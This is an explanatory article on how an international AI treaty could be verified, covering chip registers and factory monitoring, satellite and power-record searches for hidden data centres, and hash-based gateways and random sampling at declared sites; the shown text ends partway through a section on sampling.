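# Verifying an AI treaty: equipment, inspectors and the work of researchers

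## What an AI agreement would have to verify

In an international AI agreement, states would make promises about how they build or use advanced artificial intelligence. They might promise to keep projects below a certain size, to test a system before releasing it widely, or just to tell each other when a large project begins. No agreement to limit or pace AI development exists as of December 2026. Part of the difficulty, as in arms control, is that a state that holds back while its rival continues may only weaken itself. Neither state therefore has much reason to sign unless it can check whether the other is complying.

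Verification covers the processes and tools by which one party gains confidence that another is following the agreed rules, usually by having a good chance of detecting a violation. Enforcement is what states do after detecting one, such as imposing sanctions or export controls, leaving the deal or, in the extreme case, attacking. Different bodies can do the two jobs. In nuclear affairs, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Choosing rules worth checking is a third task. An inspector might prove that an AI system scored below the limit on a test of dangerous knowledge, but the limit might still be in the wrong place.

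The verifier, which could be a rival government or an international body, checks whether the operator is complying with the agreement. The operator is the party whose chips, staff or models are checked. It could be a state, or a company that the state has bound by law. Technical papers call the operator the "prover".

The verifier would mostly look at computation. Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on examples. Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference. Both happen on AI chips, which are processors specialised for this kind of arithmetic, and large developers link thousands of them together in data centres. Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The number of FLOP in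 a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times the fraction of that speed the run achieves, times the number of seconds it lasts. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip.

### Four claims to check

A useful breakdown of the task comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not yet gone through peer review. They start from declarations. Each operator reports, in confidence, which large groups of chips it owns and what it used them for. If every declared use obeys the rules, and no large use has gone undeclared, then every large use obeys the rules. There are two ways to cheat on each half of that sentence, which leaves the verifier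 with four claims to establish:

1. The operator produced its declared models and outputs in the way it reported.
2. Those models, data and code have the properties that the rules demand.
3. The declared uses account for all the large-scale computing done in known data centres.
4. No hidden data centres exist, and no large scattered collections of chips under one owner's control.

Suppose a company reports that it spent March training a medical model. It might have trained something else and be showing the inspectors a decoy. It might have trained the model it reported, but that model might break a rule on biological data that the company hopes nobody will test for. The medical model might be genuine and harmless but have used only half of the building's chips, while the other half ran a forbidden project. Or the declared site might comply with the rules while the forbidden project runs in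 a warehouse two provinces away.

A rational cheat picks the route least likely to be detected. If the verifier has a 90% chance of catching the first three kinds of violation and a 20% chance of finding the warehouse, the chance of catching a careful violator is about 20%, and spending more on the first three does almost nothing to raise it. The objection that nobody could verify China's compliance amounts to saying that at least one of the four claims would stay this hard to verify. Baker and colleagues note an exception, which is that an operator could commit several kinds of violation at once, each too small to notice, that add up to a larger one. They suggest a buffer, for instance setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

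Some promises require less than the full set. A state can show that it ran a certain safety test on a certain model without anyone having to search for warehouses. A search becomes necessary when a state promises that something did *not* happen, and most proposals for limiting AI include such a promise.

The framework covers only large-scale activity, which it defines as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. This limit is partly meant to avoid intruding on small users, but the framework acknowledges that a powerful model might be dangerous even without being deployed at scale.

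### Two reference agreements

How hard verification is depends on what the parties have promised. Two proposals mark out much of the range.

Daley proposes the milder one in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy outlet. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a specified amount of computation on covered chips, and would prohibit undeclared or unmonitored runs of that size. National law would oblige AI companies, cloud providers and the owners of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A jointly governed secretariat would receive narrow reports of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for access to a site when something looked wrong. The parties would agree beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

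This deal sets no caps, so both countries could go on building larger models, but each would gain warning. Daley thinks the deal is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a lead might prove decisive, the leading country loses by giving warning, and better monitoring equipment will not persuade it to sign. Daley assumes the favourable case without arguing for it, and uses the two-country version to isolate the problems, since a real regime would also need the other states that host chips.

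The demanding proposal came in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty to halt progress towards AI much more capable than humans, possibly for decades. Four numbers define the treaty's limits.

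| Limit | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | No training run may exceed it |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | No further training of an existing model may exceed it |
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Runs above it need a prior report and approval |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Must stand in a declared, monitored facility |

The Strict Threshold is below the amount of compute leading developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. The threshold is deliberately low to allow for better algorithms. The 16-chip figure is consistent with the compute thresholds. Running in a fast, low-precision mode at half their top speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored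 cluster could reach the monitored band but could hardly reach the prohibited one in a practical time.

Within 120 days of the draft treaty's entry into force, each state would have to bring every covered cluster on its territory into declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips' locations, types and quantities, with serial numbers where available. It would have to renew the register at least every 90 days. A training run in the monitored band would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories and track new chips until they were installed. If inspectors could not establish what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off. Companies could keep running existing models for customers, and the draft allows for exceptions such as medical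 technology and self-driving cars.

The draft also restricts research, including work on better training algorithms, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Each state would name an agency to police these restrictions at home. The United States and China could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations and interview researchers. A research division of the treaty organisation would coordinate the interviews. The two countries would form the initial Executive Council, each with a veto over the technical body that runs the system. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

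Daley's deal requires little verification of the second of the four claims, because the property to be checked is mostly the size of a run. Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that there were no undeclared runs. The MIRI draft requires verifying all four claims and more, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm with very few chips, and accounting for data centres won't reveal that work.

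Baker and colleagues are also concerned with larger computations than the MIRI draft is. On the assumptions given above, two thousand H100s running for two months, which is near the bottom of what they count as large, would perform about ten times the computation of MIRI's Strict Threshold. A verification system good enough for Baker and colleagues' purposes could therefore miss a serious violation of the MIRI draft.

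### Why computation is harder to check than uranium

Advocates of AI agreements often take nuclear inspection as their model. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using seals, cameras and visiting inspectors. AI chips share some of the features that make this monitoring possible. They are expensive, few companies can make the most advanced ones, and the large data centres that house them are easy to spot from their buildings and electricity use. Baker and colleagues chose to account for chips because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up almost no space.

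The resemblance weakens once the inspector is inside. Uranium for a bomb contains a much larger share of the isotope uranium-235 than uranium for a power station, and an instrument can measure that share in a sample. But a chip does the same arithmetic whether the model it is working on is forbidden or permitted. The differences are in the program, the data and the running total of operations, none of which is visible from outside the machine. Daley compares AI to biotechnology, where the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

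Computation leaves some physical clues. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so Scher and colleagues suggest that slow cables could confine a cluster to inference. This would help enforce a ban on all large training, but inspectors could not use it to tell a permitted training run from a prohibited one, and it depends on algorithms that may change. Scher and colleagues also expect that checking what an existing model is used for would be much harder than detecting the training of a new one.

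Another difficulty is proving that no undeclared run took place. A verifier can confirm a declared run by asking for the records and repeating part of the work, but to rule out other runs it has to account for every relevant chip, in known and unknown buildings. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, since a state can hide an enrichment plant, but the amount of material needed for a given bomb design doesn't change. The amount of computation needed for a given AI capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year, according to the historical estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, in a little over four years a run at MIRI's Monitored Threshold would achieve what now takes a run at the Strict Threshold, which is a hundred times larger. This is the main argument for including research in the treaty, though many scientists will find the idea repellent. Unless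 algorithmic progress is slowed, the verifier will have to search for smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually for ordinary computers.

Inspectors may also learn things they were not sent to check. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States was asking for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. On-site inspectors could help settle doubtful cases, but they could also use their visits to spy. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Daley draws on this episode, and on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, for the idea that arms control is rare because giving one side enough access to reassure it also exposes the other.

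In AI the exposure could be severe. The declarations Baker and colleagues have in mind include model weights, training data and code, which are the most valuable things an AI company owns, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Even from records of chip use, a rival could learn how fast a country can gather computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. The operator also has to consider what a rival could deduce in the future, because the rival may keep the records and analyse them later with better AI. Daley's central claim is that these problems make each other worse. Better analysis catches more violations, but it also extracts more secrets from the same data. The operator then wants to hand over less, which leaves more doubt for domestic opponents to exploit.

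Baker and colleagues, like Daley, favour separating the result of a check from the confidential material behind it. The equipment would take in much of that material but release only a verdict, and the operator could confirm that nothing else left. Baker and colleagues outline plausible ways to build this and think that states could eventually rely on it, while Daley considers it still conjecture that the separation would hold against a hostile state. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Baker and colleagues also say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and that operators could probably get around the equipment-based checks until much more work is done.

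### The politics in December 2026

Governments are a long way from either reference agreement. Some of the pressure for restraint has come from inside the industry, including a July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies titled "Pacing the Frontier". When Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, he and President Donald Trump agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House text put the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese text "in" November, as ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reported in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

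Even a modest measure like an incident channel requires preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

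On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, to include an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article does not list verification as a topic. Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

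Trump and Xi agreed at their 19 November meeting that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. A verifier would therefore have no text to check conduct against. It is unclear from these reports whether officials held a formal session of the new dialogue in November, or whether anyone raised verification. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Neither the United States nor China signed a separate international call on AI issued in Paris that month.

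## Counting AI chips and looking for hidden data centres

Suppose a government suspects that a rival is running a forbidden project in a warehouse. It could search for the warehouse. It could also work out how many AI chips the rival ought to have, count the ones at declared sites, and ask about the difference. A serious verifier would do both, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that the count should carry more of the weight. (Scher later co-wrote the MIRI draft treaty.)

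Their main reason is that a large project doesn't need a large building. In distributed training, developers split one training run across several sites that exchange updates over long-distance networks. Google has already trained some of its Gemini models across more than one data centre. Scher and Thiergart imagine a project that spreads 100,000 H100s over twenty sites. Even if this made the run 30% more expensive, a state that wanted to cheat could still afford it. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide it. But the state would still have to get the chips, and splitting them between sites wouldn't shrink the gap they leave in the records.

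They also point out that most data centres have little to do with AI. By the estimate they use, other kinds of computing use more than 80% of data centres' electricity. Requiring every medium-sized data centre to admit inspectors would send them into classified government networks that may have no AI chips. Few companies can make AI chips, so a count can start from a small number of places.

### From the factory to the register

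A factory called a fab etches the logic chip, the part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic, onto silicon. Another company makes the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside it. A packaging plant joins the two, and a server maker installs the finished chip in a server. Most of these stages have very few suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and three firms make most of the memory. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than twenty relevant fabs.

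Inspectors at a fab would check that the plant has the capacity its owner claims and that no chips leave it unrecorded. They could install cameras, audit the stock and interview employees, and each firm would document every handover to the next. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would extend monitoring from memory and logic chips through packaging and testing to server assembly, and would require any plant that inspectors cannot monitor to stop making AI chips. Monitoring several stages lets inspectors cross-check output, since a packaging plant can't produce more AI chips than it has memory for.

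One precedent is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which gave inspectors thirteen years of access to former missile production sites. They could watch the exits and weigh, or in some cases X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. An AI chip fits in a briefcase, so watching the exits would achieve less by itself.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, argues that fabs for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build in secret today, and that this will probably stay true for some years. The study covers only technical feasibility. Factory inspections would be politically awkward, because much of the work would take place in Taiwan, possibly with Chinese inspectors, and China would have to admit foreigners to the domestic chip industry it is building.

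Factory monitoring covers only new chips. For the millions already sold, Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia and Huawei and from the firms that build servers. National authorities would see the complete records, and foreign inspectors could check samples.

Owners would then declare what they hold. A few declarations would cover most of the world's AI computing capacity, because five American companies own over 70% of it, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. To keep the register up to date, the MIRI draft also requires owners to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval, and it counts a broken chip as a working one until the treaty organisation has certified its destruction.

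Next, inspectors visit the declared sites and look for a random sample of the listed chips, using their unique identifiers. If 1% of the chips on a list are missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, roughly the same whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000. Detecting a diversion of 0.1% would take a sample about ten times larger. Cameras and guarded exits would keep the count valid between visits. Scher and Thiergart think a register and physical counts could be working within a year, given the political will, whereas chips that securely report their own location are at least two years away.

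The last step is to reconcile the three sets of figures. The number of chips produced, minus those destroyed, still in stock or on their way to a customer, should equal both the number that owners declare and the number that inspectors find in the buildings.

The figures would never match exactly, often for innocent reasons. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that vendors record a sale when the hardware reaches their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. Weeks or months can then pass before the chips are running. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes a delay of one quarter, which implies that only 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating by then. A mismatch can also be a sign of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of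 server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls this pattern consistent with the smuggling of about $3 billion worth of chips.

### A million chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten do this calculation with public figures. Of the 20.2 million AI chips produced worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of this could probably be traced too, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They give no calculation for that last step, so it's best to treat the million as an informed guess.

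The "chips" in this sum are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which gives the same 20 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also reports Epoch's total in that unit. Since one recent Google chip counts as 2.3 H100s, inspectors would have to find a different number of physical chips.

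A million H100-equivalents would fill 100 clusters of 10,000, or 10 clusters of 100,000. All 4.5 million would fill 450 of the smaller clusters or 45 of the larger ones. Many of these chips are probably scattered among universities and small firms with nothing to hide. But under the MIRI draft's assumptions about chip speed, a single cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass the treaty's Strict Threshold in 1.2 days.

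Koopmanschap and Barten use the million as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since nobody can hide more chips than have gone missing. This works only if the traced chips are where they should be, but Epoch's figures identify who owns the chips and don't show where they are. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers buildings that house about 15% of the stock, or 3 million H100-equivalents. If a state recruited one of its own companies to a secret project, it could use chips that the calculation counts as traced. Physical counts at declared sites would close this gap, but nobody has carried them out. The total also omits some chips, because the sales data described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* cover only five major vendors: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

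The accounts would need to be very accurate to settle the question on their own. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million, and a cluster of 10,000 is about 0.05%. Public estimates are much rougher. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), Epoch found in April 2026 that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category. This had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, as much as the whole remainder that worries Koopmanschap and Barten.

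A treaty body should do better than that, because it could demand the vendors' own ledgers. Epoch has to infer purchases from earnings reports, analysts' estimates and companies' capital spending, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A treaty body would also have more to count. The 20.2 million figure seems to describe the end of 2025, and Nvidia alone shipped almost three times as much computing capacity that year as in 2024.

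The missing chips are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases alone add up to about 300,000. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 1.12 million for China seems to leave out smuggled chips, since it is 5.5% of the total and Epoch put China's share at "just over 5%" before it included them. If so, a large part of the missing chips may be in China, one of the two countries that matter most to a treaty.

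### Searching for undeclared sites

The verifier has to look for whatever the accounts cannot explain. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how a site's visible features change as it gets smaller. The table combines their findings with Scher and colleagues' calculations of how long each cluster would need to reach the Strict Threshold.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | What shows from outside | Koopmanschap and Barten's judgement |
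|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Under 3 hours | Heavy cooling plant and power supply | Difficult to conceal, though not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 days | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a small building | Mostly detectable if nobody is hiding it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Much harder to distinguish |
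| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | No distinctive outward sign |

**Satellites** can look for data centres even in a state that refuses all cooperation, because they don't need its permission. The best clue is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. Infrared images can also help, because the chips turn electricity into heat that has to leave the building.

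The evidence that satellites can identify data centres as small as 10 MW is thin. It comes from an open-source classifier by Joshua Clymer, which identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample therefore had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the method might begin to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure is based on this analysis alone, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures from better angles, but they too show only the exterior, and a state can close its airspace to them.

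**Electricity records** can reveal a load that barely changes between day and night, which is unusual for a commercial building. The verifier needs the power company's cooperation to get them. At 10 MW the list of candidates is manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and a search would also have to cover smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could visit every aluminium smelter to check that it is still a smelter. But the same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and a load of that size would not stand out among the millions of commercial customers in the United States alone.

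**Construction and supply records** include building permits, company documents and records of equipment sales. Epoch used such records to find likely sites for its catalogue, then confirmed the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. Some of these records are public and others can be obtained only with legal powers, but a state can keep its own projects out of all of them. Small sites leave fewer records because they employ fewer people and attract less attention.

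**Intelligence** ranges from informants to listening devices. Koopmanschap and Barten expect little from intercepted network traffic, because most of the distinctive traffic in a training run stays inside the site. Instruments that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a country. People may be more useful, because a data centre needs technicians, suppliers and researchers, and any of them might talk to a foreign agency or become a whistleblower. Nobody has published a figure for how small a site intelligence services could find this way.

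Scher and colleagues give similar size estimates. They say that sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, that intelligence services can probably find sites down to around 10,000, that 1,000 is unclear, and that the search may become quite difficult below 100. This agreement offers limited reassurance. Koopmanschap and Barten's 10,000 applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. They say that if a state is actively concealing its sites, the verifier cannot rule out hidden ones of between 10,000 and 100,000. Scher and colleagues are estimating what intelligence services could do, which outsiders can't check. A treaty would need to catch governments that do their best to avoid discovery, and neither paper reports a trial against one.

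A state can search its own territory much more easily than outsiders can, because it can require owners to report, read complete sales records and send in the police. Scher and colleagues rate interviews and human sources as very useful to domestic authorities for finding clusters as small as 100 H100-equivalents, but only somewhat useful to foreign verifiers at any size. Domestic searches can therefore deal with a private company that cheats, but if the state itself is cheating, the people with the best search powers work for it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

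Even an honest state would need time to bring all its clusters under monitoring. The timetable in the MIRI draft's appendix is slower than the treaty's own 120-day deadline. Clusters above 10,000 come under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but the smallest take up to two years.

### Scattered clusters, smuggled chips and better hardware

Distributed training is the biggest obstacle to finding data centres by looking for their buildings. If 100,000 H100s were split evenly across twenty sites, each site would be smaller than those satellites have been shown to find. How much this matters depends on the limit in the treaty. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ceiling for a training run at 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 117 days to reach it, so a violator would have to risk using a very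 conspicuous site or do the extra work of splitting the run. Under the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴, a thousand H100s could break the rule in 12 days without any splitting. The draft therefore depends on finding clusters so small that Scher and colleagues themselves aren't sure anyone can find them, at least from outside.

Smuggling complicates the count because factory records, even if sound, show that a smuggled chip exists but give the wrong location for it. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably been smuggled into China. They propose that inspectors monitor smuggling networks, repair shops and informal resellers, which could narrow down where the missing chips went. The suspected state's government may not know where all the chips are either. If it failed to produce 300,000 of them, inspectors would struggle to tell whether it was hiding them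 or couldn't find them.

As hardware becomes more efficient, data centres that do the same work become harder to detect from outside. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend in which computation per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a cluster that draws 10 MW today could be replaced in five years by one that does the same work on about 1 MW, well below the range where satellites have proved reliable.

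However, this applies only to chips that escape monitoring in future, because the ones already hidden don't get more efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if factory inspection works, the verifier has to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. That hidden stock should shrink, since AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years. But better algorithms let the remaining hidden chips train a more capable model each year. As the computing needed for a violation falls, Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail before factory monitoring or the control of declared sites does. Each year without an agreement also adds unrecorded chips that inspectors would have to find.

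## Checking what a declared data centre is computing

Suppose a site has passed the count, with 100,000 H100s in the building, all on the register. The owner reports that the chips are used only to run a finished chat model for paying customers. Inspectors who walk through the building will see the same running machines whether or not the report is true. The verifier has to establish that the site's outputs came from the model the owner names and that serving customers used nearly all of the chips' computing.

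A data centre's owner won't let a rival read customers' messages or copy the model. One way to check the computing without allowing either is to record everything that enters or leaves the site in a form the verifier can't read, and later open a small random part of the record in a sealed room. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* follows a single customer's request through such a system. The paper is a working draft from MIRI, published partly so that engineers and security experts could point out mistakes.

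### One request, from customer to verdict

The request reaches the site over a fibre-optic cable as packets, which are small blocks of data. A network tap on the cable reads the passing data and computes its hash, a short string of digits that works as a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the data changes the hash completely, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data. The tap sends the verifier only the hashes. The owner gets the same hashes and can recompute them to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.

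The owner keeps the original data and writes a manifest, a detailed declaration of what the site did. One entry might record that one sequence of hashes covers the answer to a customer's request, and the next that the following sequence covers a file download. The verifier's version can be limited to labels like these. A private version also contains the text and the settings needed to repeat the calculation.

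Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner must feed the matching data into a verification facility. In Cankaya's design this could be as small as three racks of computers, cut off from all other networks, in a guarded room in the owner's building. The computers there check that the data produce the hashes the verifier holds. Then they load the declared model, run the request again and compare the new answer with the recorded one. The machine doing the heavy calculation receives the request but not the recorded answer, so a compromised machine can't pass by copying it. Other software checks whether the work obeyed the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list. Both parties then receive a short result.

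An owner who can't produce data that match a hash has failed the challenge. If the data match but the rerun gives a different answer, the owner may have misdescribed the work, or something may have malfunctioned. If the computers in the facility give different results from one another, no result leaves the room until someone has found out why.

The system depends on the verifier having the hashes before it chooses which ones to challenge. This prevents the owner from inventing an explanation only for the records that are challenged. A false account would have to cover all the records in advance.

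### Cameras, seals and meters

None of this works if the owner can bypass the tap or run a second cable through the wall. Seals show whether someone has opened a cabinet, and cameras record who has handled the equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check on site, as the IAEA does. They also suggest following the IAEA in checking a building's design during construction, so that the finished site has no hidden rooms. Cankaya proposes adding sensors that raise an alarm if the servers give off suspicious radio or sound signals. These precautions protect the other instruments but don't show what the chips are computing.

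Analogue sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. Baker and colleagues propose using them for "compute accounting", in which the verifier works out how much computing the declared jobs should have needed and compares it with the readings. Signs of undeclared work could include declared jobs that ran more slowly than they should have, chips that drew more power than the jobs required, or a pattern of readings that doesn't fit the jobs. Suppose a site has the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and the declared jobs should keep them busy for 14 hours a day, but the meters imply 20. The six unexplained hours are a quarter of the site's capacity, equivalent to 25,000 H100s running round the clock.

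Real discrepancies would be smaller and harder to interpret. The power a job needs depends on how efficiently its code uses the chips, and Baker and colleagues list predicting this as an open research problem. A 1% error at this site would be equivalent to 1,000 chips, enough to break the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold. Baker and colleagues conclude that checks from outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. Reducing the error might require a sensor on every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less exact. Power readings can also help distinguish training from inference, but not a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

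Cankaya's draft includes an optional test of the machines' memory. The verifier asks a server for a randomly chosen piece of data it should hold and times the reply, since fetching the data from another machine would take longer. To check that the server holds nothing else, the verifier fills its whole memory with random data and then asks for samples. If the server answers correctly and in time, the random data must have overwritten whatever was there before. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a test over a network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

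### A gateway for all the site's traffic

Tapping the links between chips would reveal the most about the computation. But those links carry enormous streams of intermediate numbers, and Baker and colleagues think that tapping all of them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the building. The site's connection to the outside world is much slower and carries the questions and answers themselves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) therefore proposes a tap there, called a Secure Gateway Device. The design is the most detailed of its kind in the literature covered here.

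The gateway is just inside the point where the site decrypts incoming internet traffic. It hashes each packet's payload (the content) but not the header, which holds the addressing information used to deliver the packet. If the site also encrypts its internal links, the gateway hashes the encrypted version and the owner has to keep the keys for later.

Both parties agree beforehand how many packets go into one hash. The paper's example uses 150, with each packet carrying one token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose the model answers one customer in 120 tokens and the next in 70. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the owner finds both requests and sends them to the verification facility with their answers. The facility runs both requests again, rebuilds the stream of 150 packets and hashes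 it. A matching hash is strong evidence that the declared model produced the answers the site sent out.

The number of packets to hash together is a compromise. Hashing each packet separately would make each check quick but produce a vast number of hashes, while a single hash for a whole month would require the facility to redo a month's worth of computation to check it. Very small groups would also let the verifier guess the contents. A typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash the entire vocabulary in advance and look up each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about six tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together.

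The gateway also guards against hidden messages. An owner who had run a forbidden job might hide the results in ordinary-looking packets, using header fields that the sender can fill in freely or the timing of the packets. The gateway therefore overwrites those fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. A party that chose the random numbers alone could use them to send messages, so each party's machine commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two. The design does not need a processor that both parties trust.

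The gateway is meant to make a forbidden job useless by keeping its results inside, but it doesn't stop the job from running. Cankaya and colleagues accept that a job could still be worth running if its result fits into a very short message, and they leave that case to other checks, such as compute accounting.

They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labour. They don't price a full installation, but they estimate the storage needed for a site of 100,000 chips. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token travels in its own 200-byte message, the site sends out 40 gigabytes a second, or 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Hard drives to hold a year of this data would cost the owner about €22.5 million. The verifier's hashes, at one per token, would fill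 another 200 petabytes, costing about €3.6 million at the same price per drive. At the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use, the chips alone would cost $3 billion, so storage would add less than 1%. The storage figures are upper bounds, and more efficient packaging of the data could reduce them by several orders of magnitude.

Nobody has built the device. A software simulation of part of it handled about 39 megabits a second, and the site in the storage estimate would need roughly 8,000 times that. Speed is probably the easier problem, because similar equipment already exists, such as the 60 commercial devices that the Frankfurt stock exchange uses to tap and timestamp its network traffic. Security is more doubtful, because the design assumes that data can leave the building only through the gateway, and the gateway can't remove data hidden in the model's answers. If reruns reproduce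 those answers only approximately, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of a large site could, in the worst case, smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

### How many records to check

Rerunning everything would take a second data centre, so the verifier relies on random samples, as inspectors do when they look for missing chips. If a share *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, then

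detection probability = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

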